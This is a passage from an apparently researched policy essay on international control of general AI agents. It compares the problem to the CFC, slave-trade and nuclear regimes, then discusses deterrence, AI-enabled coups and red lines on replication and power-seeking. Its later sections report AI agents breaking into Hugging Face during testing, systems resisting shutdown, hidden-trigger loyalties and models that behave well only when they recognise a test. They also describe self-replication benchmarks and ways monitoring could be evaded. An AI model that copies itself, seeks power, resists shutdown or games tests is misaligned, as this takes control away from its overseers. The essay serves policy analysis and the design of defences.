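AI services also differ from CFC replacements because a company that improves its services improves the parts of a general agent, whereas switching to a replacement chemical didn't make a factory better at making CFCs. Better services therefore may not close the profit gap between services and agents. If an agent always earned 5% more than services, the gain from cheating would grow from $500,000 to $50 million as a firm's profit from services grew from $10 million to $1 billion. Governments should set fines as a multiple of the violator's profit so that the fines grow with the gain from cheating.

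Services also have to stay competitive. Under MIRI's proposed freeze, someone who secretly trained a better model would have a growing advantage over everyone who obeyed. Foam makers faced a similar temptation when the legal chemical ran short. A regulator could watch for cheating by tracking what people pay for unregistered agents on illegal markets. A high price would suggest that suppliers are scarce or afraid. A falling price would suggest that the ban is failing or that demand is fading, and the regulator would need to know how many people were buying to tell which.

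Substitutes can also be dangerous. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are very powerful greenhouse gases, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes. Governments had to agree on a separate phase-down of HFCs in 2016, and world production and consumption of them peaked only in 2023, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Some AI services, such as any that can design pathogens, would likewise need their own controls.

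### Why copying changes the problem

Seizures that would cripple a smuggling business would barely affect the supply of a dangerous model's weights. Every tonne of illegal CFC-11 takes raw materials and a factory to make, and when the navy seized a slave ship, the owner had to buy another. Weights cost almost nothing to copy, so if 1,000 people hold them and police delete 999 copies, the remaining person can supply everyone again the same day.

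Unlike CFC-11, software also leaves no trace in the atmosphere. Scientists concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 partly because its emissions in eastern China rose and fell along with those of carbon tetrachloride, its raw material. AI chips are the nearest equivalent to that raw material, but a violator needs far fewer of them to run a model than to train one.

Even enforcement as effective as the CFC ban's would not be enough if no defence could contain a rogue agent. Emissions of CFC-11 peaked at roughly 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s, and the illegal revival added about 13,000 tonnes a year. By that rough measure the treaty still prevented 96% of the harm, and the ozone layer could absorb the rest. In the earlier example of a thousand capable builders and no working defence, enforcers had to stop 99.99% of the agents. None of the six cases shows that a worldwide ban can do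 that, though some people would surely have tried harder if a single failure could have ended civilisation.

### Trade measures

The Montreal Protocol's trade ban is the most encouraging precedent, because the parties never had to impose it. Barrett explains that the threat was credible because the countries carrying it out would have benefited from keeping CFC production from moving outside the treaty. Harsher punishments are often less credible, since they also hurt whoever imposes them. The United States declared Colombia uncooperative on drugs in 1996 and 1997, which exposed it to aid cuts, but coca kept spreading there.

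The obvious measure against general agents is to refuse AI chips to countries outside the agreement, as MIRI proposes. This costs chip makers sales, but a government that fears a rival's agents may accept the loss. Refusing to buy what foreign agents produce would be much harder. The Montreal negotiators considered banning goods made with CFCs that no longer contained any, and experts judged this unworkable. A customs officer would likewise struggle to tell whether a computer program or market analysis came from a general agent.

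It also matters who imposes the penalty. Under the Kyoto climate protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions limit was supposed to make up the excess plus 30% in the next period. But it could demand a generous limit for that period before agreeing to take part, so Barrett calls this a "phantom" penalty. World Trade Organization rules instead let the injured party retaliate. In 2003 the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida citrus, and the United States dropped its illegal steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. MIRI's draft is closer to Kyoto in this respect, because it would let the United States and China each veto inspections on its own territory.

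### Payments to comply

In 1833 Britain set aside £20 million, about 5% of its GDP, to compensate slave owners in its colonies. The money bought the owners' acceptance, but the law kept the freed slaves in compulsory "apprenticeships", and the owners treated them no better than before. Campaigners argued that slavery had continued even though the country had paid to end it, and Parliament ended the apprenticeships in 1838. A government that pays a company to give up general agents should release the money in stages, as inspectors confirm that the company has done so.

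The protocol's Multilateral Fund spreads its money over thousands of projects. According to the fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, it has given $4.5 billion to 144 developing countries, an average of about $31 million each. An AI fund could similarly pay for inspection equipment and give poorer members cheap access to good services, so they would gain less by cheating.

Payments can backfire if they exceed the cost of complying. Barrett describes how a climate scheme paid factories to destroy HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant. The factories could earn almost twice as much from these payments as from selling the refrigerant, so they had a reason to make more of both. If governments paid generously for every general-agent project that shut down, people would start projects just to close them.

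### Licensing and liability

The drug conventions allow licensed companies to produce opioids for medicine, which keeps essential painkillers legal but also gives the companies a reason to sell too much. Companies supplied pharmacies with 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012, according to American drug-enforcement data. A licensed AI provider would likewise profit from customers who run agents continuously, so regulators should examine the provider's sales as well as its safeguards.

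Exemptions need the same scrutiny. The Montreal Protocol lets manufacturers use ozone-depleting chemicals as ingredients for other products. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that rising emissions from this legal use, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

Comparing records can expose illegal trade. EIA (2025) found that developing countries' reported production of HCFCs, an earlier replacement for CFCs, had exceeded their reported consumption every year since 2014. The total excess is about 1.5 times the latest annual consumption. Stockpiles or reporting errors may explain some of it, but the mismatch gives investigators a place to start. Comparing chip sales with a register of declared chips would give them a similar starting point.

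Liability works best when prosecutors can prove the offence from things they can see. At first, slavers could often escape conviction if a warship caught them before they had loaded any slaves. Britain therefore sought treaties that let courts condemn a ship with no slaves aboard if its equipment showed it was a slaver. The same reasoning favours judging AI systems by observable features such as their permissions. Harsh sentences deter less when people don't expect to be caught, as the drug trade shows.

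### Rewards for informants

Informants exposed some of the hardest cases. Pasechnik revealed the Soviet programme, and traders who thought they were talking to customers told EIA's investigators about CFC-11. But both disclosures came late. If the Soviet programme employed an average of 30,000 people between 1975 and 1989, it produced one decisive defector in about 420,000 person-years. Soviet employees faced terrible penalties and closed borders, so insiders elsewhere should be more willing to talk, but a general agent may need only a few builders, which would leave few people able to inform.

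Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans and did not stop him, partly because it was unclear whom to tell. An agreement on general agents would need a well-known office to receive reports of such plans and pay for them.

What a reward is paid for matters more than its size. Britain paid naval crews a bounty for each slave they freed, which gave captains a reason to wait until an empty slave ship had loaded its victims before seizing it. Similarly, a reward for exposing a working general agent would tempt an informant to wait until the builders had finished. Governments should pay at least as much for a report made while the agent is still being planned.

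## Deciding who may keep general agents

A government that bans general agents may still want one for itself. A rogue agent could hack a bank one day and order laboratory supplies the next, and the people chasing it may want a system with equally broad abilities. Drexler would say that a team of services can do that work, but a frightened government might not want to rely on one.

Governments could agree to ban general agents entirely. Otherwise, they could let one state or coalition keep the agents and police everyone else, give the agents to an international body, or let rival states each keep some and hold one another in check. Anything short of a universal ban creates a two-tier regime, in which a few parties keep a capability they deny to the rest. Diplomats have argued about such regimes since 1946, when the United States had the only atomic bombs and offered, on certain conditions,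 to give them up.

### The Baruch Plan

The offer began with a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Their consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, assumed that inspection alone could not control atomic energy. As *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021) describes, they proposed that a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, own all the world's uranium mines, refineries and dangerous plants, and do the weapons research itself. Countries could run power stations under its licence. The agency would spread its plants among several countries so that, if it collapsed, no single state would be left with all of them.

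Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. Under his version, which he announced on 14 June 1946, violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto, according to OSTI's *International Control*. The process would start with a survey of Soviet uranium and facilities, while the United States kept its bombs until a late stage. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both before he decided whether to continue.

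Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with the United States destroying its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. The veto would stay, and each country would punish its own violators. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a veto.

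Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed even with better diplomacy, because it had several problems that were each enough to make it fail. Any first step would have left one side exposed, and inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them which Soviet plants to bomb. Neither government much wanted the plan to succeed, either. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1948 that Russia "uses axle grease where we use fine lubricating oils", but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

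This is a single case, and historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. But two of the obstacles would probably recur in any negotiation over general agents. The country with the best agents and its rivals would each want the other side to give up its agents first. The leading country might also overestimate its lead, as Groves did.

AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons in some ways. Private companies are developing it, and a successful test produces no flash or tremor that would reveal it. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can retaliate after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which a state has enough. A state with the second-best general agent may therefore never feel safe enough to stop developing better ones.

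### An international custodian for AI

Rufo Guerreschi's Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI wants to try again and campaigns for a treaty led by the United States and China. In *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, Guerreschi suggests that governments draft the treaty in a constituent assembly, much as delegates draft a national constitution. That could prevent one negotiator from rewriting the terms in his own country's favour, as Baruch did. It would help less with a leader like Stalin, who wanted the atomic bomb more than an agreement.

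A custodian is attractive because its agents would belong to no country, so a state that gave up its own agents would not have to accept a rival's superiority. Inspectors would also have only one holder to check.

But two ideas in the 1946 design work badly for software. Spreading plants among countries preserved a balance because each plant was only part of the whole, whereas a host country that seized one data centre running the custodian's agent would have a complete copy. Engineers could reduce this risk by splitting the encryption key for the weights so that, for instance, any four of six countries had to supply their shares before the agent could start. But the data centre would still hold the whole model while the agent was running.

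The other idea was "denatured" fuel, uranium that the authority would treat so that power stations could use it but bomb makers could not. This was technically impossible, though the consultants believed in it. A custodian that handed out models with the dangerous abilities trained out of them would have much the same problem, because people who have a model's weights can often train those abilities back in. It would do better to keep the models on its own computers and sell access to them.

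### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain

After 1946 governments gave up on taking the bomb from everyone and tried to stop it from spreading. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. The treaty counts a state as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China meet that test.

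Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, bars the five nuclear-weapon states from giving anyone nuclear weapons or helping other states make them. Under Article II, all other parties agree not to make or acquire them. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of technology. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline. Article III requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. Any party can leave the treaty on three months' notice.

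A similar treaty for AI could not use a cut-off date so easily, because a general agent is harder to identify than a nuclear explosion. Governments could argue for years about whether a company's product in 2026 was one. Ambitious states would also hurry to qualify before the date. Negotiators would instead have to name who may keep general agents, which makes the privilege harder to disguise.

Nine states have nuclear weapons today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls this record impressive, with good reason, since President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The same record would be less reassuring for general agents. Fear of retaliation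 can deter a bomb's owners, and the bomb does nothing without them. A general agent can escape its owner, so even four extra holders might be too many.

### What kept most states inside

Three things seem to have helped, though nobody can say how many states would have stayed out of the nuclear business anyway.

The first was protection. Germany and Japan could build a bomb but have relied on an American promise to defend them. When South Korea began to doubt that promise in the early 1970s, it started a secret weapons programme, which it dropped under American pressure. Allies still tend to seek another protector before trying to build a bomb. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that in 2025 several European states, including Germany, wanted nuclear arrangements with France and Britain to supplement the American ones. Promises of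 security are not always kept, however. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances that Russia signed in 1994 and broke twenty years later.

States without general agents would want protection against rogue agents and against the states that hold general agents. A promise to help would be weak protection, since an attack might be over in hours. Capable defensive services that run on the unarmed states' own computers, and that the holders cannot switch off, would protect them better.

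Access to civilian nuclear technology gave states something to lose by breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it also taught them skills useful for weapons. Iran developed its uranium enrichment while a party to the treaty. Access to AI services would be a much bigger reward than access to reactors, because every industry could use them. But the knowledge it spread would also be closer to what is needed for a forbidden general agent, since a good service and a general agent can use the same model.

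Argentina and Brazil each had a nuclear programme that worried the other, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities. The inspections reassured each country about what the other was doing, so both could hold back. Both later joined the NPT. This is a hopeful case for rivals who want to stop, although neither country had a bomb to give up.

### The quarrel over disarmament

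The weakest part of the bargain has been Article VI. The world's nuclear arsenals shrank from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to 12,187 in January 2026. But SIPRI expects the total to start rising again, and no treaty now limits the American and Russian arsenals. Kimball (2026) writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to comply with Article VI.

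The parties met in New York that spring to review the treaty and, for the third time in a row, failed to agree on a final document. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the line and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which had been under international safeguards.

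Even without that dispute, the states with no nuclear weapons would have gained very little. The five disagreed about almost everything else but worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. They cut a call to begin disarmament negotiations, leaving a request for "constructive dialogue". IPS reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said it was "simply wrong" to assume that other states would keep their commitments regardless.

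Most states without nuclear weapons have so far accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though it lets five states keep theirs. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal in more than half a century. This suggests that an unfair regime can last a long time if leaving is dangerous and staying is useful. States that resent the arrangement have backed a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the ban treaty's first review conference ended in late 2026 with a joint declaration. Agreement was easier because no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty.

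Given the experience with Article VI, an AI agreement that lets anyone keep general agents should set an expiry date on that right. For example, the right could lapse after five years unless a majority of the states without agents voted to renew it. Holders would dislike this, and a powerful one might ignore the vote, but it would then be clear to everyone which commitment it had broken.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

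Rivals might hold one another in check without any treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that something like this is already emerging, and named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. Sabotage could escalate from hacking that spoils a training run to missile strikes on a data centre. If each side expects this, neither has much to gain from an all-out bid for dominance.

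The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM does not rest on retaliatory strikes. A submarine captain can retaliate after an attack, but a saboteur who notices a successful bid for dominance a month late may have nothing left to threaten. MAIM therefore depends on each state being able to detect a dangerous project in time and disable it without starting a war.

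A project that will produce a general agent can look from outside like one that will produce a translator, so it is difficult to detect in time. False alarms are dangerous too, because each one might lead to an attack on something harmless. Suppose two states each review the other's projects once a month, with a 1% chance each time of mistaking ordinary work for a bid for dominance. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 91% (1 − 0.99^240).

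Sabotage also gets harder if the rival disperses its computers. If an attack on one site succeeds 80% of the time, the chance of disabling all five sites of a project that can continue at any one of them is only 33%. A state that expects sabotage therefore has strong reason to disperse its computers and defend its networks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for deterrence over an AI race, but warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only threat left would be ballistic missiles. It also predicts that deterrence would slow AI down but not stop it permanently.

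The original proposal includes measures to address some of this. Governments would tell each other in advance which steps would follow which provocation, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the impulse to sabotage will exist whether or not anyone likes it, so it is sensible to channel it into a stable form. That is a good answer to people who would rather not have such threats, but a weaker one on observability, because letting a rival see inside a data centre takes the same equipment and trust as a treaty. The threat of sabotage could make a government more willing to admit inspectors, but the inspections would still be needed.

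MAIM also does not cover most rogue agents. Nobody will bomb a rented server to stop a hobbyist's money-making agent. An attack that disables a data centre's monitoring before it disables the agent could let the agent escape.

### Fewer holders, fewer accidents

The main case for a two-tier regime comes from the risk model. With the same 1% yearly chance per actor and a defence that fails one time in ten, cutting the number of holders from ten to two lowers the ten-year risk of devastation from 9.5% to about 2%. A government that thinks somebody is bound to have general agents will want there to be few holders.

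A universal ban would allow no state to keep agents, but some might build them secretly, and a fair comparison between a ban and letting a few states keep agents has to count that risk. Suppose two states want to keep agents and 20 others could build one. Under a universal ban that most of the 20 think is fair, each of them has a 0.1% chance a year of producing a rogue agent, or 0.02 expected rogue agents a year in total. If the two states are instead allowed to keep agents openly, they add 0.02 a year between them. If the other 20 then feel cheated or threatened and their chance triples, they produce 0.06 a year, which brings the total to 0.08, compared with 0.02 under the ban.

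With four times as many rogue agents, the world gains only if the holders' agents cut the defence's failure rate to less than a quarter of the rate services could achieve alone. If exclusion did not change how the other states behaved, cutting it to less than half would be enough. Few states have withdrawn from the NPT, which supports this milder assumption. But leaving the NPT is public and building a bomb takes years, while a state with a downloaded model could defect quietly.

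An agent that escaped from an enforcer would also be more dangerous than most, because it would probably be among the strongest in existence, it might know how the defence worked, and other systems might be set up to obey it. The average failure rate therefore understates the danger from the holders.

### Monopoly and the seizure of power

A sole holder could misuse its agents even if they never escaped. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI that can outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking would let a small group take over a state, including an established democracy. Forethought's summary, *AI-enabled coups*, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters.

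"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three things that would make a coup easier. The first is a workforce of AI systems loyal only to the person at the top. Plotters have always needed soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or expose the plot, and AI systems could replace them. Second, an AI could have secret loyalties and serve the public only until someone gave it a hidden signal. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. A legal monopoly on general agents would give them that access.

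Nuclear history offers little reassurance here, because a general agent could help a president count votes, run a ministry or arrest a judge. A hydrogen bomb is no use for any of these, so having one has never made a leader much safer from their own citizens.

Adding holders raises the risk of an accident but lowers the risk of a coup. Suppose the accident risk is again 0.1% a year per holder, after accounting for the defence. Suppose also that a sole holder has a 0.5% chance a year of seizing power, and that this chance halves with two holders and falls to a third with three, because the others could resist.

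| Holders | Accident risk per year | Seizure risk per year | Combined risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.25% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.17% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.05% | 10% |

Two or three holders are safest on these invented numbers, and Plan A prefers several comparable developers for roughly this reason. If a sole holder's chance of seizing power were only 0.1%, one holder would be safest. Holders could also collude, in which case three would be no better than one.

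The two dangers can make each other worse. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI with power and could not easily use people to control it, so a misaligned system could easily take over for itself. A plotter in a hurry would also supervise a general agent poorly.

A universal ban therefore looks like the better starting point, as long as services can do most of the enforcement. An exception would be justified only if, in trials, services failed to contain a test agent and a closely supervised general agent succeeded. If governments then allowed one, they would want several safeguards, each with a way for outsiders to notice a breach.

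| Safeguard | What a breach would look like |
|---|---|
| Two rival governments must approve every use | The agent's computers draw full power at times when only one government has logged an approval |
| Several states hold shares of the key to the weights | A model elsewhere gives the same odd answers to secret test questions |
| Inspectors from states without agents visit the holders | Holders delay visits or move equipment just before them |
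| Auditors whom a rival appoints test for secret loyalties | The agent treats the same order differently depending on who gives it |
| The agent has no access to police, armed forces, courts or elections | Its list of permissions grows, or officials who object lose their jobs |
| Other states run their own defensive services | The services stop working when the holder withholds an update |
| The right to keep the agent expires on a fixed date | The holder announces an emergency shortly before that date |

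All of these work only if someone can still act on the warning. A holder whose agent can already defeat every other state has no need to hide a breach, so inspectors would also have to track how the agent performs in exercises against the other states' defences. If it starts winning most of the exercises, the inspectors should shut it down while they still can.

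## Starting with red lines on replication and power-seeking

Governments could agree on a few red lines sooner than on who may keep general agents or which systems count as general agents, questions they could argue over for years. A red line is a specific AI behaviour or use that states or developers agree never to allow. Two of the proposed red lines would directly restrict rogue agents. One prohibits autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running without human help. The other prohibits power-seeking, in which a system gains money, access or influence beyond what its task requires.

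A ban on a behaviour doesn't need a legal definition of an agent. A translation system that copies itself to a rented server without permission violates the ban, whatever kind of system it is. If inspectors trace an unauthorised copy to a network of services, they can hold the operator responsible without deciding whether the network is one system or several.

A replication ban would also barely restrict ordinary services, because a model doesn't need to copy itself to do work such as translation. Cloud software does start extra copies of a model when many customers arrive at once, but the model's owner approves this in advance, sets a maximum and can switch the copies off.

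But a red line forbids much less than a ban on general agents would. A hobbyist's money-making agent could run on one server for years without copying itself. Enforcers also usually learn of a breach only after it has happened, which is too late if no defence can contain the system.

### Proposals from Beijing to the UN

In January 2024 China's premier, Li Qiang, said at Davos that human control over AI was a red line, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. On 10–11 March, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and wrote a list of red lines. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

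Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help, and they should not act to "unduly increase" their "power and influence". The other red lines cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, adds that senior Chinese officials met the scientists on the second day and were enthusiastic.

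A treaty would need more precise wording. The red line on replication forbids an AI system from being *able* to copy itself, so a coding agent that could do so but never has might already be illegal. Banning the act instead would spare such agents. The red line also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, which Drexler's central service does, so people would have to approve each new system. Because human approval makes copying legal, a malicious builder could simply approve it. Requiring consent from the owner of the receiving computer would stop some of these builders, but not one who rents the computers honestly.

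Zeng, Guan and colleagues at the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing argue that red lines should constrain the people and organisations behind AI as well as the systems. That would help with malicious builders, since their systems may be doing exactly what the builders want.

The idea then moved from scientists to politicians. On 22 September 2025, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026. The campaign's website, Global Call for AI Red Lines, now lists more than 300 prominent supporters, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. The call let governments choose the limits, which made it easier to sign. By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any.

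The United Nations created two bodies that could prepare an agreement. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 independent experts. In July 2026 its *Preliminary Report* warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, and that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Rudaw quotes the report's finding that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions".

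The first single-topic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Bengio says that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control. The panel can supply evidence for a red line, but it can't propose one for armies, because its mandate excludes military AI and lets it inform policy but not prescribe it.

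The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met in Geneva on 6–7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries. According to IISD, Secretary-General António Guterres gave the Dialogue four priorities, which were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Delegates spoke much more about capacity. EJIL:Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) finds that universal access to AI was the one theme likely to produce commitments, and that delegates' statements contained very little about a forum for risks to peace and security.

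People in Geneva also meant different things by "red lines". Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* describes one consultation where participants wanted to prohibit or suspend uses of AI incompatible with human rights and dignity. That is a reasonable aim, but a list of such uses could be long and still omit replication.

### The calls of autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, a group of national leaders called for mandatory testing of frontier models before deployment and for reports of serious incidents to be shared. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries and the European Commission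 support the call. The signatories include Germany, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States or China.

Companies as well as governments signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six governments and ten companies. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary joined the discussions.

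The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of results. Developers promised ways to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies also agreed to explore whether a mechanism for sharing incident reports would help. The declaration mentions loss of control but not replication or power-seeking, and it sets no shared limit on risk. The French campaign group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power.

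The shutdown promise is the most relevant to rogue agents, but it covers only models "within their control", which leaves out downloaded open-weight models. The Canadian text also omits the word "verification". The Dutch text includes it, and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists it among the tasks that urgently need results. None of the versions specifies who would verify what.

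Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged UN members to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he asked the Security Council for common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But a secretary-general can't make states negotiate, and The Munich Eye's *Antonio Guterres urges AI risk framework within a year at Barbados summit* notes that he leaves office at the end of the year.

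Participants at the Barbados summit also proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power. States could offer access to these pools to countries that accept the red lines, which could make accepting them more attractive to poorer countries. A shared pool would also be easier to inspect than chips scattered among private owners.

### Testing for replication

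To test the red line on replication, evaluators have to find out whether a system can copy itself and whether it would do so without permission. Most published work is about the first question.

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced in a paper's title that AI had "surpassed the self-replicating red line". They told two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to copy themselves, and counted a success when a separate working copy was running. BGR reports success rates of 50% and 90% over ten trials. With so few trials, five successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 19% and 81%. The models also did not have to steal their own weights from a guarded company. The study therefore showed that fairly ordinary models could carry out part of the process when told to, but it did not show that they would disobey anyone to do it.

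RepliBench, which Black and colleagues at AISI published in 2025, divides replication into stages: obtaining the weights, obtaining computers, starting a copy and keeping it running. Its 86 tasks fall into 20 families. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model in the study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 families, and in nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. It still had trouble passing identity checks and making copies last. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published at the end of 2025, reported a 60% success rate on its replication tests, up from 5% in 2023.

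Testing each stage separately can't show how likely a system is to complete the whole process, but it can set an upper limit. If a system has an 80% chance of passing each of four stages, and the stages are independent, it completes all four 41% of the time. If it has only a 5% chance of passing one stage, it can't complete the process more than 5% of the time, however good it is at the others. Defenders can therefore concentrate on keeping one stage hard. Passing cloud providers' identity checks is a good candidate, though the checks don't stop an agent with a human accomplice. Protecting model weights has probably become harder since 2025, because OpenAI's strongest models can now break into AISI's well-defended simulated network.

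Developers report some of these tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models, but they largely choose what to include. In April 2025 OpenAI moved autonomous replication from the risks it formally tracked to a list of research areas. A red line would give every developer the same test to report.

Testing whether a model would copy itself uninvited takes many more trials. Evaluators could give it ordinary jobs in a sealed environment where a copy would be helpful but nobody has asked for one. If it made no copy in 300 runs, they could be 95% confident that it copies itself in less than about 1% of such runs. A company that handled a million similar jobs a day could still see up to 10,000 unauthorised copies. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs. A capable model may also behave well because it recognises the test.

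Providers should therefore also check models in use by comparing the number of copies running with the number approved. One unexplained copy would be a breach. Nobody can count the copies of open-weight models running on home computers.

### Measuring power-seeking

Power-seeking has no agreed test, because nobody has settled when a system gains power "unduly". A trading service is meant to make money, and a defensive service may need access to thousands of computers, but the same actions by another system could be the start of a takeover. A test therefore has to compare what a system gained with what it was supposed to have.

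Turner and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) gives the most precise definition of power. Roughly, a system's power in a given situation is how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose the goals are ten jobs, and a system can complete one of them now but could complete eight with a bank account and a server. Getting the account and server would raise its power from 0.1 to 0.8. But if all ten jobs were translations it could already do, the account and server would add nothing. The result depends on the list of goals, and a regulator has no neutral way to choose that list. Nobody can calculate the average for a leading model in the real world either.

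Another approach is to score behaviour in games. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses labelled scenes from 134 text adventures to count how often a player gains power or does harm. This makes comparisons between models easy to run and repeat. But some of these games reward ambition, and a model that seeks power for its character may still be fully obedient in practical tasks such as booking flights.

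Resistance to shutdown is easier to observe, because evaluators can tell the system to stop and see whether it does. According to Rudaw, the UN's panel found that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. However, a system might fail this test because it misread the order, or pass it even after persuading its owner never to give the order.

Excess resource use is probably the proxy best suited to law. Before a job starts, the operator records what it should need, say one server and $50. If the logs show three servers and $90, the system has exceeded its limits and the operator must explain why. The break-in at Hugging Face would clearly count as a breach, whether or not any agent copied itself. This proxy misses influence over people, which resource logs don't record. It also misses an owner who authorises everything, so the law would have to set maximum limits as well as requiring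 operators to declare their own.

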